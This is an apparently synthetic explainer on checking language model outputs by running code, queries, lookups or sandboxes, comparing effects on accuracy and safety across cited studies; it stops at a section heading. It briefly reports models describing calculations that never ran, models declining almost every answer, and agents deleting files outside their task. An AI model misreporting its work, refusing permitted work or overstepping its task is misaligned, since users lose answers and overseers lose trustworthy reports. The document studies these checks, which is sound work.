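# Checking language model outputs by running code or tools: effects on safety and on accuracy

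## What does it mean to check a model's answer by running something?

A large language model writes text, which may be an essay, a computer program, a database query or a command for a machine. A wrong output often reads as smoothly as a right one. One way to catch errors is to execute the program on an input with a known result, send the query to the database, or look up a figure in a reference table. An *execution-grounded check* compares a model's output with the result of running a program, test, query, simulator or other tool, or of looking something up.

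Developers use these checks to get more correct answers and to reduce the number of harmful ones that reach users. A check can serve both goals, only one, or neither, depending largely on what the system does when an answer fails the check.

Two common alternatives don't run any code or tools. One is self-criticism, in which a model rereads its own answer, looks for faults and rewrites it. The model gets no new information, so it cannot supply a fact it never learned. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested this with four models on questions that included formation energies, the energy a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements. On those questions, self-criticism corrected 35 wrong answers and made 55 right ones wrong.

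The other alternative is a second model that acts as judge. Judges are flexible, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in the verdicts of even advanced models on research and coding work. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) isolates what execution adds. In its experiment, agents (models that act through tools) counted catalogue records through an interface with planted faults. For example, the interface might ignore a search condition and return a plausible but wrong number with no error message. Without any guard, 74.0% of the agents' answers were wrong. When a judge could block suspicious results but saw no further evidence, 70.8% were still wrong. When the same judge also saw the results of extra queries that tested the count for consistency,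 the figure fell to 6.1%. A judge can therefore be part of an execution-grounded check if it sees the result of a real run.

A check counts as running something only if the code or tool actually runs. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, confirmed ten records in which a model's response described a calculation that never took place, all from smaller models. A borderline case is one variant of the method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), in which the model narrates, line by line, how its program would execute. This counts as self-criticism under the definition above, because the narration comes from the model rather than from running the program.

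### Kinds of check

The most familiar kind of check is the unit test, which pairs an input with the output a program should give for it. Suppose a program should square a number but doubles it instead. It fails a test with input 3, because it returns 6 rather than 9, but passes a test with input 2, because squaring and doubling both give 4. For this reason, researchers separate *visible tests*, which a system may use while it works, from *hidden tests*, which they keep back to score the result. If the only visible test for squaring used input 2, the doubling program would seem correct until the hidden tests ran. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has three tests per problem; Chen and colleagues showed the model one and hid two.

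A second computation can check a number. One problem in the benchmark of Ran and colleagues has air flowing inward at 3 metres per second, 500 kilometres from the centre of a cyclone, in a layer 1 kilometre deep, and asks how fast the air rises. What enters through the side of the cylinder must leave through the top, so the speed *w* follows from the inflow *u*, the depth *d* and the radius *R*:

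*w* = 2*ud*/*R* = 2 × 3 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.012 metres per second.

Eleven of the 16 model configurations dropped the factor of two in at least some of their runs and returned 0.006. The programs that the models wrote ran in Python without raising an error, and only comparison with a separate reference solver exposed the mistake. Running a model's own formula prevents arithmetic errors but does not correct a wrong formula. The comparison also works for algebra. *AMTFV* (2026) gives an example about chocolate bars that cost *c* and vanilla bars that cost *c* + 2, in which the candidate answer 8*c* + 6 passes only if the difference between it and the correct expression simplifies to zero.

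Database queries suit this kind of check because they can be run directly. To find the number of orders from 2023, a model might write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023` in SQL, the standard query language. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) count a query as correct if it runs and its result matches the answer the question implies. A user rarely knows that answer in advance, but the returned table can still reveal an error. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. A query that requires the same order to have both statuses returns an empty table, since each order has only one status. The empty result suggests that the query should find the two groups of customers separately and take their overlap.

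Other claims require a lookup. Polat and colleagues' verifier extracts the molecular formula that a model gives for a compound such as ampicillin and compares it with the entry in PubChem, a public chemical database. A formula must match exactly, while a formation energy may deviate within a set tolerance. Unlike a unit test, a lookup also returns the correct value when the model's answer is wrong.

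Where the output is an action, a system can try it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command to clear out old build files and compile again. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove only the build folder in one workspace and the source code and entire version history in another. Someone who reads only the command can't tell which will happen. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a summary of the observed effects to a separate model. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the snapshot if the model blocks them. *SetupX* (2026) uses the same mechanism to repair software installations. Its agent tries a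 repair, keeps it if it works and rolls it back if it does not.

The lightest kind of check inspects a command before it runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) checks whether the shell can parse a command, whether the named program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. This doesn't execute the command, but it does run the parser and look up the program and its options. For example, the text search program `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but the list of options extracted from its help text may lack it, in which case a strict check would reject a valid command. The check also can't determine whether a command is sensible, only whether the machine can carry it out as written.

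### Three uses of the result

A system that has run a check can use the result to choose among candidates, to repair the answer or to withhold it.

Choosing requires several attempts at the same task. In *best-of-N*, the system generates N candidates and returns either the first that passes the visible tests or the one with the highest score. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) uses the first definition. Choosing creates no new answers, so it fails whenever every candidate is wrong. The room for improvement can still be large. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an early code model that solved 33.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with a single program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.4% of the problems.

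Repair means giving the model the result of the check and asking it to try again. A *recovery* is a wrong answer that the new attempt corrects, and a *breakage* is a right answer that it makes wrong. Breakages can happen because checks sometimes flag correct answers, and the model may then change them.

Withholding means giving no answer, or blocking an action, because of a check's result. SilentGuard, a system by Dip and colleagues, withholds a count if it fails a consistency check. The number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. Suppose 120 records meet A and the interface ignores condition B. Both partial queries then return 120, and their sum is 240 instead of 120, so the count cannot be trusted. The software around the model holds the number back, and the final answer is that the count cannot be determined.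 The check shows that the number is unreliable but does not produce the right one. A confidence score can also trigger withholding without running anything, so a fair test of a check compares it with such a score at the same budget.

Systems often combine these uses. When Caper blocks a command, it also returns a reason to the agent, which can then start a repair by looking for a safer route.

The three uses have a short history, and the models in it are long out of date. In 2022 the CodeT system of Chen and colleagues had a model write both programs and tests, ran each program on each test, and favoured large groups of programs that passed many of the same tests. With the strongest model, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 47.0% to 65.8%. In April 2023 Self-Debug had models repair their programs using execution results, which raised accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests. A month later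 *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let models criticise their answers using a search engine or a code interpreter. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match rate rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search, but only to 55.2% when the same procedure ran without it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested self-correction without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

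### Accuracy and safety

*Accuracy* here is the share of all tasks that end with a correct answer. A withheld answer does not count as correct, even if withholding it was the right choice. *Safety* is how rarely a system releases an output or takes an action that causes a specified harm, so a safety claim is of little use unless it names the harm. Three harms recur in this literature: a wrong answer presented as right, a security flaw in a program, and a broken rule, such as an agent deleting files it had no reason to touch for its task.

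The difference between accuracy and safety is clearest in security. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes a model-written program that creates files containing random numbers. The program passed all its unit tests, but it built a directory path from unsanitized outside input, which would let an attacker reach folders that should be off limits. When the researchers applied a method meant to steer the model toward secure code, the new version contained only the import lines and an empty function. It would pass every security test because it had no code to attack, but it was useless.

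Unit tests missed the flaw because they were *functional* tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes functional tests, which check the behaviour that the task requires, from security tests, which feed in hostile input to see whether a program has a particular weakness. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) counts a program as a useful outcome only if it passes all the tests of both types. This is *joint success*, which means that a single attempt does the task correctly and breaks no security or safety requirement.

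When the safety concern is wrong answers presented as right, a correct answer is always safe, so safety and accuracy differ only when the system withholds an answer. A system that replied "cannot be determined" to every question would never mislead anyone, but its accuracy would be zero. Dip and colleagues therefore grade each answer as correct, wrong or unknown.

An agent can finish its task but break a rule, such as by leaking a password, or it can follow the rules without finishing the task. Wu and colleagues record whether a task ends in harm, in safe completion, or in safe refusal, where the agent declines or pauses before any harm occurs. Completion and refusal are equally safe, but only completion gets the work done. Althoubi similarly argues that a verifier that inspects commands would be safe but useless if it refused all of them.

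### An example with 100 answers

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, so its accuracy before any intervention is 70%. A check flags 24 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right answers | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All answers | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The *detection rate*, the share of wrong answers that the check flags, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The *false alarm rate*, the share of right answers that it flags, is 7 out of 70, or 10%. The final accuracy and safety also depend on what the system does with the 31 flagged answers. If it tries to repair them, the outcome depends on how many of the 24 wrong answers it corrects and how many of the 7 right answers it makes wrong. If it withholds them, it releases 69 of the 100 answers, so its *coverage* is 69%. Its *selective risk*,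 the share of released answers that are wrong, is 6 out of 69, or about 9%.

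## How does a check raise accuracy, and when can it lower it?

Suppose the system in the 100-answer example tries to repair the 31 flagged answers. It corrects 12 of the 24 wrong ones and breaks 1 of the 7 right ones. The wrong answers are now the 12 it failed to fix, the 6 that the check never flagged and the 1 it broke. The total falls from 30 to 19, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81%.

### The error rate after repair

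Polat and colleagues turn this count into a general formula. It needs five rates:

- *e*₀, the share of answers that are wrong at the start
- *rd*, the detection rate
- *rp*, the repair success rate, meaning the share of flagged wrong answers that the new attempt corrects
- *φ*, the false alarm rate
- *ρ*, the share of falsely flagged answers that the new attempt breaks

A wrong answer becomes right only if the check flags it and the repair then succeeds, which happens with probability *rd* × *rp*. All other wrong answers stay wrong. A right answer becomes wrong only if the check flags it by mistake and the new attempt breaks it, which happens with probability *φ* × *ρ*. Adding the two groups gives the error rate after repair, *e*₁:

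*e*₁ = *e*₀ × (1 − *rd* × *rp*) + (1 − *e*₀) × *φ* × *ρ*

In the example, this is 0.30 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.70 × 0.1 × 1/7 = 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19.

The formula assumes that the system does not change unflagged answers and that every answer ends up either right or wrong. Under those conditions the formula is exact, and experiments only need to measure the rates.

Repair raises accuracy when it fixes more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses this with two rates, the share of wrong answers that end up right (*rd* × *rp*) and the share of right answers that end up wrong (*φ* × *ρ*). To keep accuracy from falling, the first rate must be at least 3 times the second when initial accuracy is 75%, and at least 19 times when it is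 95%.

The check in the example corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 1 in 70 right answers wrong, so the ratio of the two rates is 28. If a model already gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, the same check fixes 8 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 14 of the 980 right ones wrong, and accuracy falls from 98% to 97.4%. This assumes that the rates are the same for both models, and Reitich warns that they may not be.

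*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a real case of the same effect. The models revised their answers without tools, but the change in accuracy is calculated the same way. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, started at 17.4% accuracy on school mathematics. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. Revision again corrected 35% of the wrong answers and made only 5.4% of the right ones wrong, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

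If a check has no false alarms, the second term of the formula disappears and repair can only help. Running a database query is such a check, because a query that fails to run cannot have returned the right table. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that repairing only the queries that failed to run added 1.24 to 3.72 points of accuracy in ten configurations of open models. But detection is low, because the check misses wrong queries that run. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, repair reduced the number of final queries that failed to run from 116 to 24, but accuracy rose by only 1.69 points.

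### A measurement in chemistry and materials science

Polat and colleagues measured the rates on 528 prompts about molecules and crystals, using two closed frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5) and two open-weight models (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B). Each prompt specified the relevant conditions, such as the crystal form, so that an answer could not be right under one reading and wrong under another.

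Their verifier extracts claims from the model's text and runs the least demanding test first. Checking the syntax settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, searching a database for the compound's identity settled 48.7%, and consulting tables of measured or computed properties settled the rest. When a claim fails, the verifier supplies the reference value and prompts the model to redo that claim, leaving the claims that passed unchanged.

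Among the answers that contained a readable molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. The verifier detected 82% of the wrong formulas, and repair succeeded for 97% of those. If we ignore breakages, the equation predicts an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. Across 444 pairs of prompt and model, repair fixed 86 formulas and broke only 6.

The close match shows that the measured rates are consistent with each other, but it is weak evidence for anything more because the equation is true by construction. The repair rate is high partly because the grader and the verifier both took their formulas from PubChem, so a model could be marked right by copying what the verifier gave it.

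The 4% leaves out answers in which the extraction program found no formula. If those count as failures, accuracy on formulas rose from about 63% to 75%. A simpler method did better. When the researchers looked up every compound in PubChem beforehand and put the result in the prompt, only 0.2% of readable formulas were wrong and 4.8% of answers had no readable formula. For formulas, the main advantage of checking first was therefore that it needed 3.2 times fewer look-ups.

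Looking everything up in advance worked poorly for crystals. The search found an entry for only about a fifth of the materials, and the entry was sometimes for the wrong material. For rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, it returned the structure of a different form. A verifier that looks up the specific claim can avoid this mistake.

The average also hides large differences between models. Net corrections in the table are recoveries minus breakages.

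| Model | Formula errors before | Formula errors after | Net corrections, formulas | Net corrections, formation energies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | +1 | +5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 | +3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | +23 | +18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | +58 | +1 |

The two open-weight models account for nearly all the gain on formulas. None of the changes for the two closed models was statistically significant. Polat and colleagues attribute this to the closed models' high starting accuracy. That explanation fits GPT-5.5, which had almost no errors to fix, but it fits Claude Sonnet 5 less well, because a tenth of its formulas were wrong and most of those errors remained after the check.

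Three conditions mostly explain when a check raises accuracy across models and types of question. The model's answers must still contain errors to fix, the verifier must be able to parse those answers, and when it flags an error, it must also supply the fact the model lacks.

### Errors left to fix

Models gave correct formulas for famous compounds but often made up formulas for obscure ones. Before any correction, the error rate was 0% for the best-known group of compounds and 58% for the most recent group, which included new drugs such as sotorasib. Even a very good verifier can do little to raise accuracy on the best-known group, because there are no errors to correct.

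Polat and colleagues then tried the method on two other subjects. The first was the half-lives of 63 isotopes, meaning the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay. Accuracy rose from 81% to 91%. It rose from 98% to 99% for famous isotopes and from 44% to 76% for superheavy and exotic ones. Here the closed models seemed to benefit too. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, although neither gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

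The second subject was physical constants, such as the charge of the electron. Both closed models got all 35 constants right without help. With the verifier on, Claude Sonnet 5 got one wrong (97.1% accuracy) and GPT-5.5 got two wrong (94.3%). These drops are far too small to be significant, but they are in the direction the equation implies, because when *e*₀ is zero, a repair step can change accuracy only by making right answers wrong.

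### Answers the check can read

Across claim types, the model corrected 80 to 97% of the wrong claims that the verifier flagged. The share of wrong claims that the verifier detected varied far more, from 19% to 94%, so Polat and colleagues call detection the bottleneck.

A check improves accuracy little when it detects few errors. For formation energies, the verifier caught only 19% of the wrong values, and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. Qwen3-235B had the most room to improve, with 59% of its formation energies wrong, but the verifier detected none of the 57 errors it could have caught, so the model's accuracy barely improved.

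Formatting alone can have the same effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers tested separately, got half of its molecular formulas wrong. It wrote them with typographic subscripts, as in C₉H₈O₄, which a person could read easily but the extraction program could not parse. The check therefore caught almost none of the errors, and they remained in the answers.

The verifier also caught fewer of the wrong formulas during live correction (82%) than when it examined stored answers (92%). In live use, the model has to restate the claim in a form that the program recognizes, and it doesn't always do so.

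Misreading a model's answers can even make accuracy appear to rise when it hasn't. In the first analysis of the physical constants, the verifier appeared to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. The researchers checked the flagged answers by hand and found that about 23 of the 29 marked wrong were correct. The models had written values such as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the program that read the answers had dropped the exponent. When asked to correct these answers, the models restated the same numbers in plain characters, which the program could read. With a better parser, accuracy went from 95.0% to 95.7%, essentially no change. In the formula results, the share of answers unreadable because of subscripts was almost identical before and after correction (23.8% and 24.1%), so this problem does not explain the gain there.

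### Does a flag have to supply the answer?

Better detection alone may not raise accuracy. Polat and colleagues added a second detector for formation energies, which flagged a value when eight samples from the same model disagreed with each other. Where the program could read the values, detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed level or rose slightly.

There were two reasons for this. The new detector raised false alarms almost everywhere, flagging 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and it supplied no reference value. Only 46% of the answers the models redid after such a flag were correct, because a model that never learned a value tends to replace one wrong guess with another.

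Self-criticism has the same weakness. It introduced more errors in formation energies than it corrected, and it changed the error rates for formulas and crystal structures by at most one percentage point. The researchers also tested Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises. Formula errors fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, but errors in formation energies and crystal structures did not improve.

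Models are poor at finding their own errors without an outside source. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) inspected 100 passages in which models reviewed their own reasoning and found that 90 were stock phrases reporting no problem. Stricter review doesn't solve this. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge each answer nine times and compared three rules, which flagged an answer if any, most or all of the verdicts were negative. Stricter rules caught more errors but also flagged more correct answers. Under all three rules, revision broke more answers than it fixed.

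A flag can be useful even without the right answer. A model can often redo a faulty calculation, though it can't do the same for a molecular formula it doesn't know. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested this on algebra. Their software picks out equations while the model is writing and evaluates both sides at sample values. If the two sides differ, the software interrupts the model, adds a note with the two conflicting numbers and lets the model continue. The note contains neither the correct step nor the final answer.

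On 2,700 problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest of three open models and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. Depending on the model, the software found a faulty equation in 22 to 72% of the wrong answers, and 21 to 51% of those ended up correct. That recovery rate is well below the 80 to 97% in the chemistry study, but it was enough to raise accuracy. About 82% of the strongest model's gain came from problems that it had solved in some attempts and failed in others, so the note seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

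More than half of the strongest model's answers in this experiment contained an equation that failed the check, but only 37.6% of its unassisted answers were wrong, so many of the flagged answers would have been right anyway. Accuracy among flagged answers still rose by 10.2 points because more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A check can raise accuracy despite frequent false alarms if the model usually keeps its right answers after they are flagged.

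How much information a model needs to correct an error seems to depend on the model as well as the task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models a reliable signal of which answers were wrong. Some models corrected their wrong answers more often than a random reshuffle of the answers would have, and others less often.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested parts of the feedback separately in a programming experiment. Three very small code models retried 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Showing a model its failing program led to 8 solutions. Adding facts from the test run raised this to 26, while adding generic remarks in a similar form raised it to 11. Fresh attempts with no feedback also produced 26 solutions. The benefit of adding the facts is tentative, because a small separate sample suggested the opposite.

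### Checking the quantity that decides the answer

Users often need a correct formula or formation energy only to work out something else. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks that require this extra step. Some asked for a compound's molar mass (the mass of a standard amount of it), some for the heavier of two compounds, and some for the more stable of two crystal forms.

Checking the formulas and energies did not improve accuracy, which was 83% without the verifier and 80% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The verifier flagged 58% of the outputs, but of the 205 flags audited, 203 were irrelevant to the final answer. Even when a wrong formula had led to a wrong answer, correction fixed the answer in only 28% of cases, because the model could still make a mistake in the arithmetic that followed. Needless revisions also made 8% of the originally correct answers wrong.

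The researchers then added a step that computed the final quantity from the database values and gave the result to the model if the model's answer differed. On the same tasks, accuracy rose from 83% to 90%, as 19 wrong answers became right and 5 right answers became wrong. Almost all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which rose from 73% to 100%. DeepSeek v4 Pro fell from 96% to 92%.

This supports the idea that a check should cover the quantity the answer depends on. The success is limited, though, because the verifier had by then computed the answer itself. That is easy for a molar mass, which is a sum of atomic weights, but many questions can't be answered with such a simple calculation.

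### When the check is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference is right for the question, which it wasn't for band gaps. A band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material. The database values came from a standard approximate calculation that puts band gaps 1 to 2 electronvolts below laboratory measurements. The models gave the laboratory values, so a simple comparison with the database flagged 116 answers as errors when 107 of them were correct experimental values.

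Polat and colleagues found this before using the comparison for their main results. If they had used it for repair, the verifier would have given the models a worse number, and the models would probably have accepted it. A model's tendency to adopt supplied values raises *rp*, but it also raises *ρ* when the supplied value is wrong.

The fix is to settle the convention in advance, or to accept any answer that is right under a documented convention. For formation energies, where calculation and experiment differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, accepting both conventions cleared just 9 flagged answers, and most of the errors there were real. Among the physical constants, one reference value had a similar fault. It assumed an outdated standard pressure, and correcting it removed all five breakages in the closed models.

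Programming tests can be wrong too, especially if the model writes them. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared tests written by the model with tests supplied by the benchmark, using models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval at the first attempt. One round of repair raised this to 92.1% with the benchmark's tests, but lowered it to 81.1% with the model's own tests.

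The model wrote ten tests per problem, and 89% of the tests had the right expected output. But all ten were correct for only 57% of the problems, and a single faulty test is enough to flag a working program as wrong.

More detailed feedback lowered accuracy further. When the model was told only that its program had failed, accuracy after one round was 88.4%, close to where it began. Accuracy fell to 81.1% when the model was also shown the failed test with its wrong expected output. The same approach could help on harder problems, where a failed test more often meant a faulty program. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.3% when it was told only whether its program had passed.

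A correct test result can also mislead if it describes an earlier version of the program. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model working programs and asked it to revise them if needed. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when it saw up-to-date test results, and 34 when it saw results from an older, faulty version. In one case, a smaller model was given a cipher program that correctly shifted letters 4 places along the alphabet, with a test report from an earlier version that shifted them 12. The old report led the model to change the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

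Repeated revision could lower accuracy even with current results. When Gao and colleagues forced the smaller model to revise its program three times regardless of the test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. This system flags every program, so *φ* in the equation is 1 and every working program is at risk. An ordinary system would stop once the tests passed.

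Gao and colleagues also tried a guard that accepts a new version only if it passes an extra set of tests, and otherwise keeps the last version that passed. The usual loop broke 13 of 135 working programs, and the guarded loop broke none. But the guarded loop repaired 93 of 135 faulty programs, compared with 100 without the guard.

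## How can a check make answers safer without making more of them right?

In this section, a system is safe if few of the answers it releases are wrong and, where an answer is a quantity, the errors are small. Suppose the system in the 100-answer example withholds the 31 flagged answers instead of repairing them. Selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong, falls from 30% to 8.7%. Accuracy also falls, from 70% to 63%, because 7 of the withheld answers were right.

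| What the system does | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Releases everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Repairs the 31 flagged answers | 81 | 19 | 81% | 100% | 19% |
| Withholds the 31 flagged answers | 63 | 6 | 63% | 69% | 8.7% |
| Withholds 31 answers at random | about 48 | about 21 | about 48% | 69% | about 30% |

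### Coverage and selective risk

The two measures come from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. The first, *f*, produces an answer to each question *x*. The second, *g*, equals 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it withholds it. If *e* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then over *N* questions:

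coverage = (sum of *g*) / *N*

selective risk = (sum of *e* × *g*) / (sum of *g*)

Withholding can remove answers but cannot add correct ones, because *g* does not change what *f* produced. Using the same rates as for repair, accuracy after withholding is (1 − *e*₀) × (1 − *φ*), which equals the starting accuracy if there are no false alarms and is lower otherwise.

Selective risk, by contrast, falls whenever the detection rate is higher than the false alarm rate, no matter how accurate the model already is. The earlier model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right. Withholding its flagged answers leaves 882 right and 4 wrong, which lowers selective risk from 2% to about 0.45%.

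For that gain, the system gives up 98 right answers to stop 16 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 6 times as much harm as a right answer does good (98/16 ≈ 6.1). In the 100-answer example the threshold is 7/24, or about 0.3, so withholding is worthwhile even if wrong answers are fairly harmless.

A system can also give fewer wrong answers without being able to tell which answers are wrong. In the last row of the table, withholding 31 answers at random cuts wrong answers from 30 to about 21, but the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore argue for comparing systems at the same coverage. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first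 gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

They also split selective risk into a part that comes from better answers and a part that comes from better withholding. At coverage *c*:

selective risk = *e*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_d

*G*ₐ is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers broken, divided by the number of answers released. *G*_d is the share of withheld answers that were initially wrong. If the check only withholds answers, *G*ₐ is zero. In the example, *G*_d is 24/31, and the formula gives 0.30/0.69 − (0.31/0.69) × (24/31) = 0.087, as before.

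The distinction matters because a system can seem good at withholding wrong answers when it is only better at answering. Zhang and colleagues used rewards to train a model to answer correctly or abstain. They compared it with the original model, which withheld answers based on a confidence score, when both answered the same share of questions. For each model, about 84% of the withheld answers were to questions the original model had got wrong, so the trained model's lower risk came from getting more questions right.

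### Tools that fail without an error message

Withholding an answer is most useful when the system can tell that a result is wrong but cannot get the right one. Dip and colleagues created this situation in the experiment behind SilentGuard. Each of the 36 tasks was to count the records in a 400-record catalogue that met two or three conditions. The interface returned only totals, so an agent could not inspect the records. The planted faults repeated on every call, so asking again produced the same wrong number. Seven open-weight models each ran every task twice under each of six fault types and twice with no fault.

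SilentGuard works in the harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls. It applies its sum test to each condition in the query, repeats a request that fails, and removes the count from the response if the second attempt also fails. The harness accepts a final answer only if the number has passed the test. After two rejected answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

| | Wrong, with faults | Right, with faults | No count given, with faults | Right, no faults |
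|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Prompt permitting "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

When faults were present, SilentGuard nearly eliminated wrong answers, but it also removed most of the right ones, so users almost never got a number. Without faults, accuracy did not change. Most of the lost right answers probably came from a single fault type, in which the interface ignored the word "not". The agents' own queries seldom used "not", so their counts were usually right, but the sum test needs it, so the test failed and the harness withheld correct counts.

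Using only a prompt, a simpler alternative to the check, had almost no effect. The prompt stated that tools can return wrong data and that agents could say the count cannot be determined. But a plausible wrong number looks the same as a right one, so the agents had no evidence that a particular count was wrong. A warning also had little effect when agents weren't told they could decline to give a count. After a warning from an earlier version of the check, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of runs, even though their stated confidence had dropped from 1.00 to 0.43.

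The warning and the permission together produced most of the improvement, but the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With SilentGuard, no model gave wrong answers more than 4% of the time. The main benefit of leaving the decision to the harness is therefore consistency across models.

Stronger models also needed the check. Without a guard, three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of runs with faults, and SilentGuard cut this to 0.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the warning with permission did nearly as well, at 2.3%, but accuracy without faults fell from 98.6% to 86.1%. When the researchers told the three models to run the sum test themselves, 4.5% of answers under faults were wrong, but accuracy without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that the models were declining to answer almost everything.

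The figures under faults come from an extreme case in which every task has a faulty tool. Dip and colleagues calculated what would happen if a quarter of tasks had one. Without a guard, the open-weight models would answer 90% of tasks with a selective risk of 24.6%. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% with a risk of 3.3%. Per 100 tasks, that is about 20 fewer wrong answers and 3 or 4 fewer right ones.

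### Faults that the check cannot see

SilentGuard gave much weaker protection against faults it was not designed for. A test with six new fault types, written after the method was finalized, ran the harness on 216 count tasks with no model involved. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that kept the counts consistent with each other. Suppose the interface matches word stems, so a search also counts records containing related words. If the opposite search leaves out those same records, the two counts still add up to the correct total and the test passes. Extra queries to the same interface can't reveal an error that all its answers share.

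A more ambitious version of the harness tried to recover the right number by counting again in a different way. It did very well on the original faults, with 57.3% of answers right and 3.0% wrong. But on the new faults, 47.2% of its answers were wrong, and 49 of those 102 wrong answers were labeled as verified. Withholding an answer can be safer than trying to repair it when the system has no trusted source for the right number.

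Silent failures are common in public research services. When the researchers sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 of them, 11 ignored at least one mistake or cut a result short with no error message. The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine services with one search filter misnamed. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

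That rise came from repairing requests, since withholding answers cannot add right ones. The system compared each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejected the misnamed filter before the query ran, so the agent could rewrite the request. This comparison worked just as well alone, leaving 21.0% of answers wrong, so the more elaborate sum test added no measurable benefit here.

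### Claims that a task is finished

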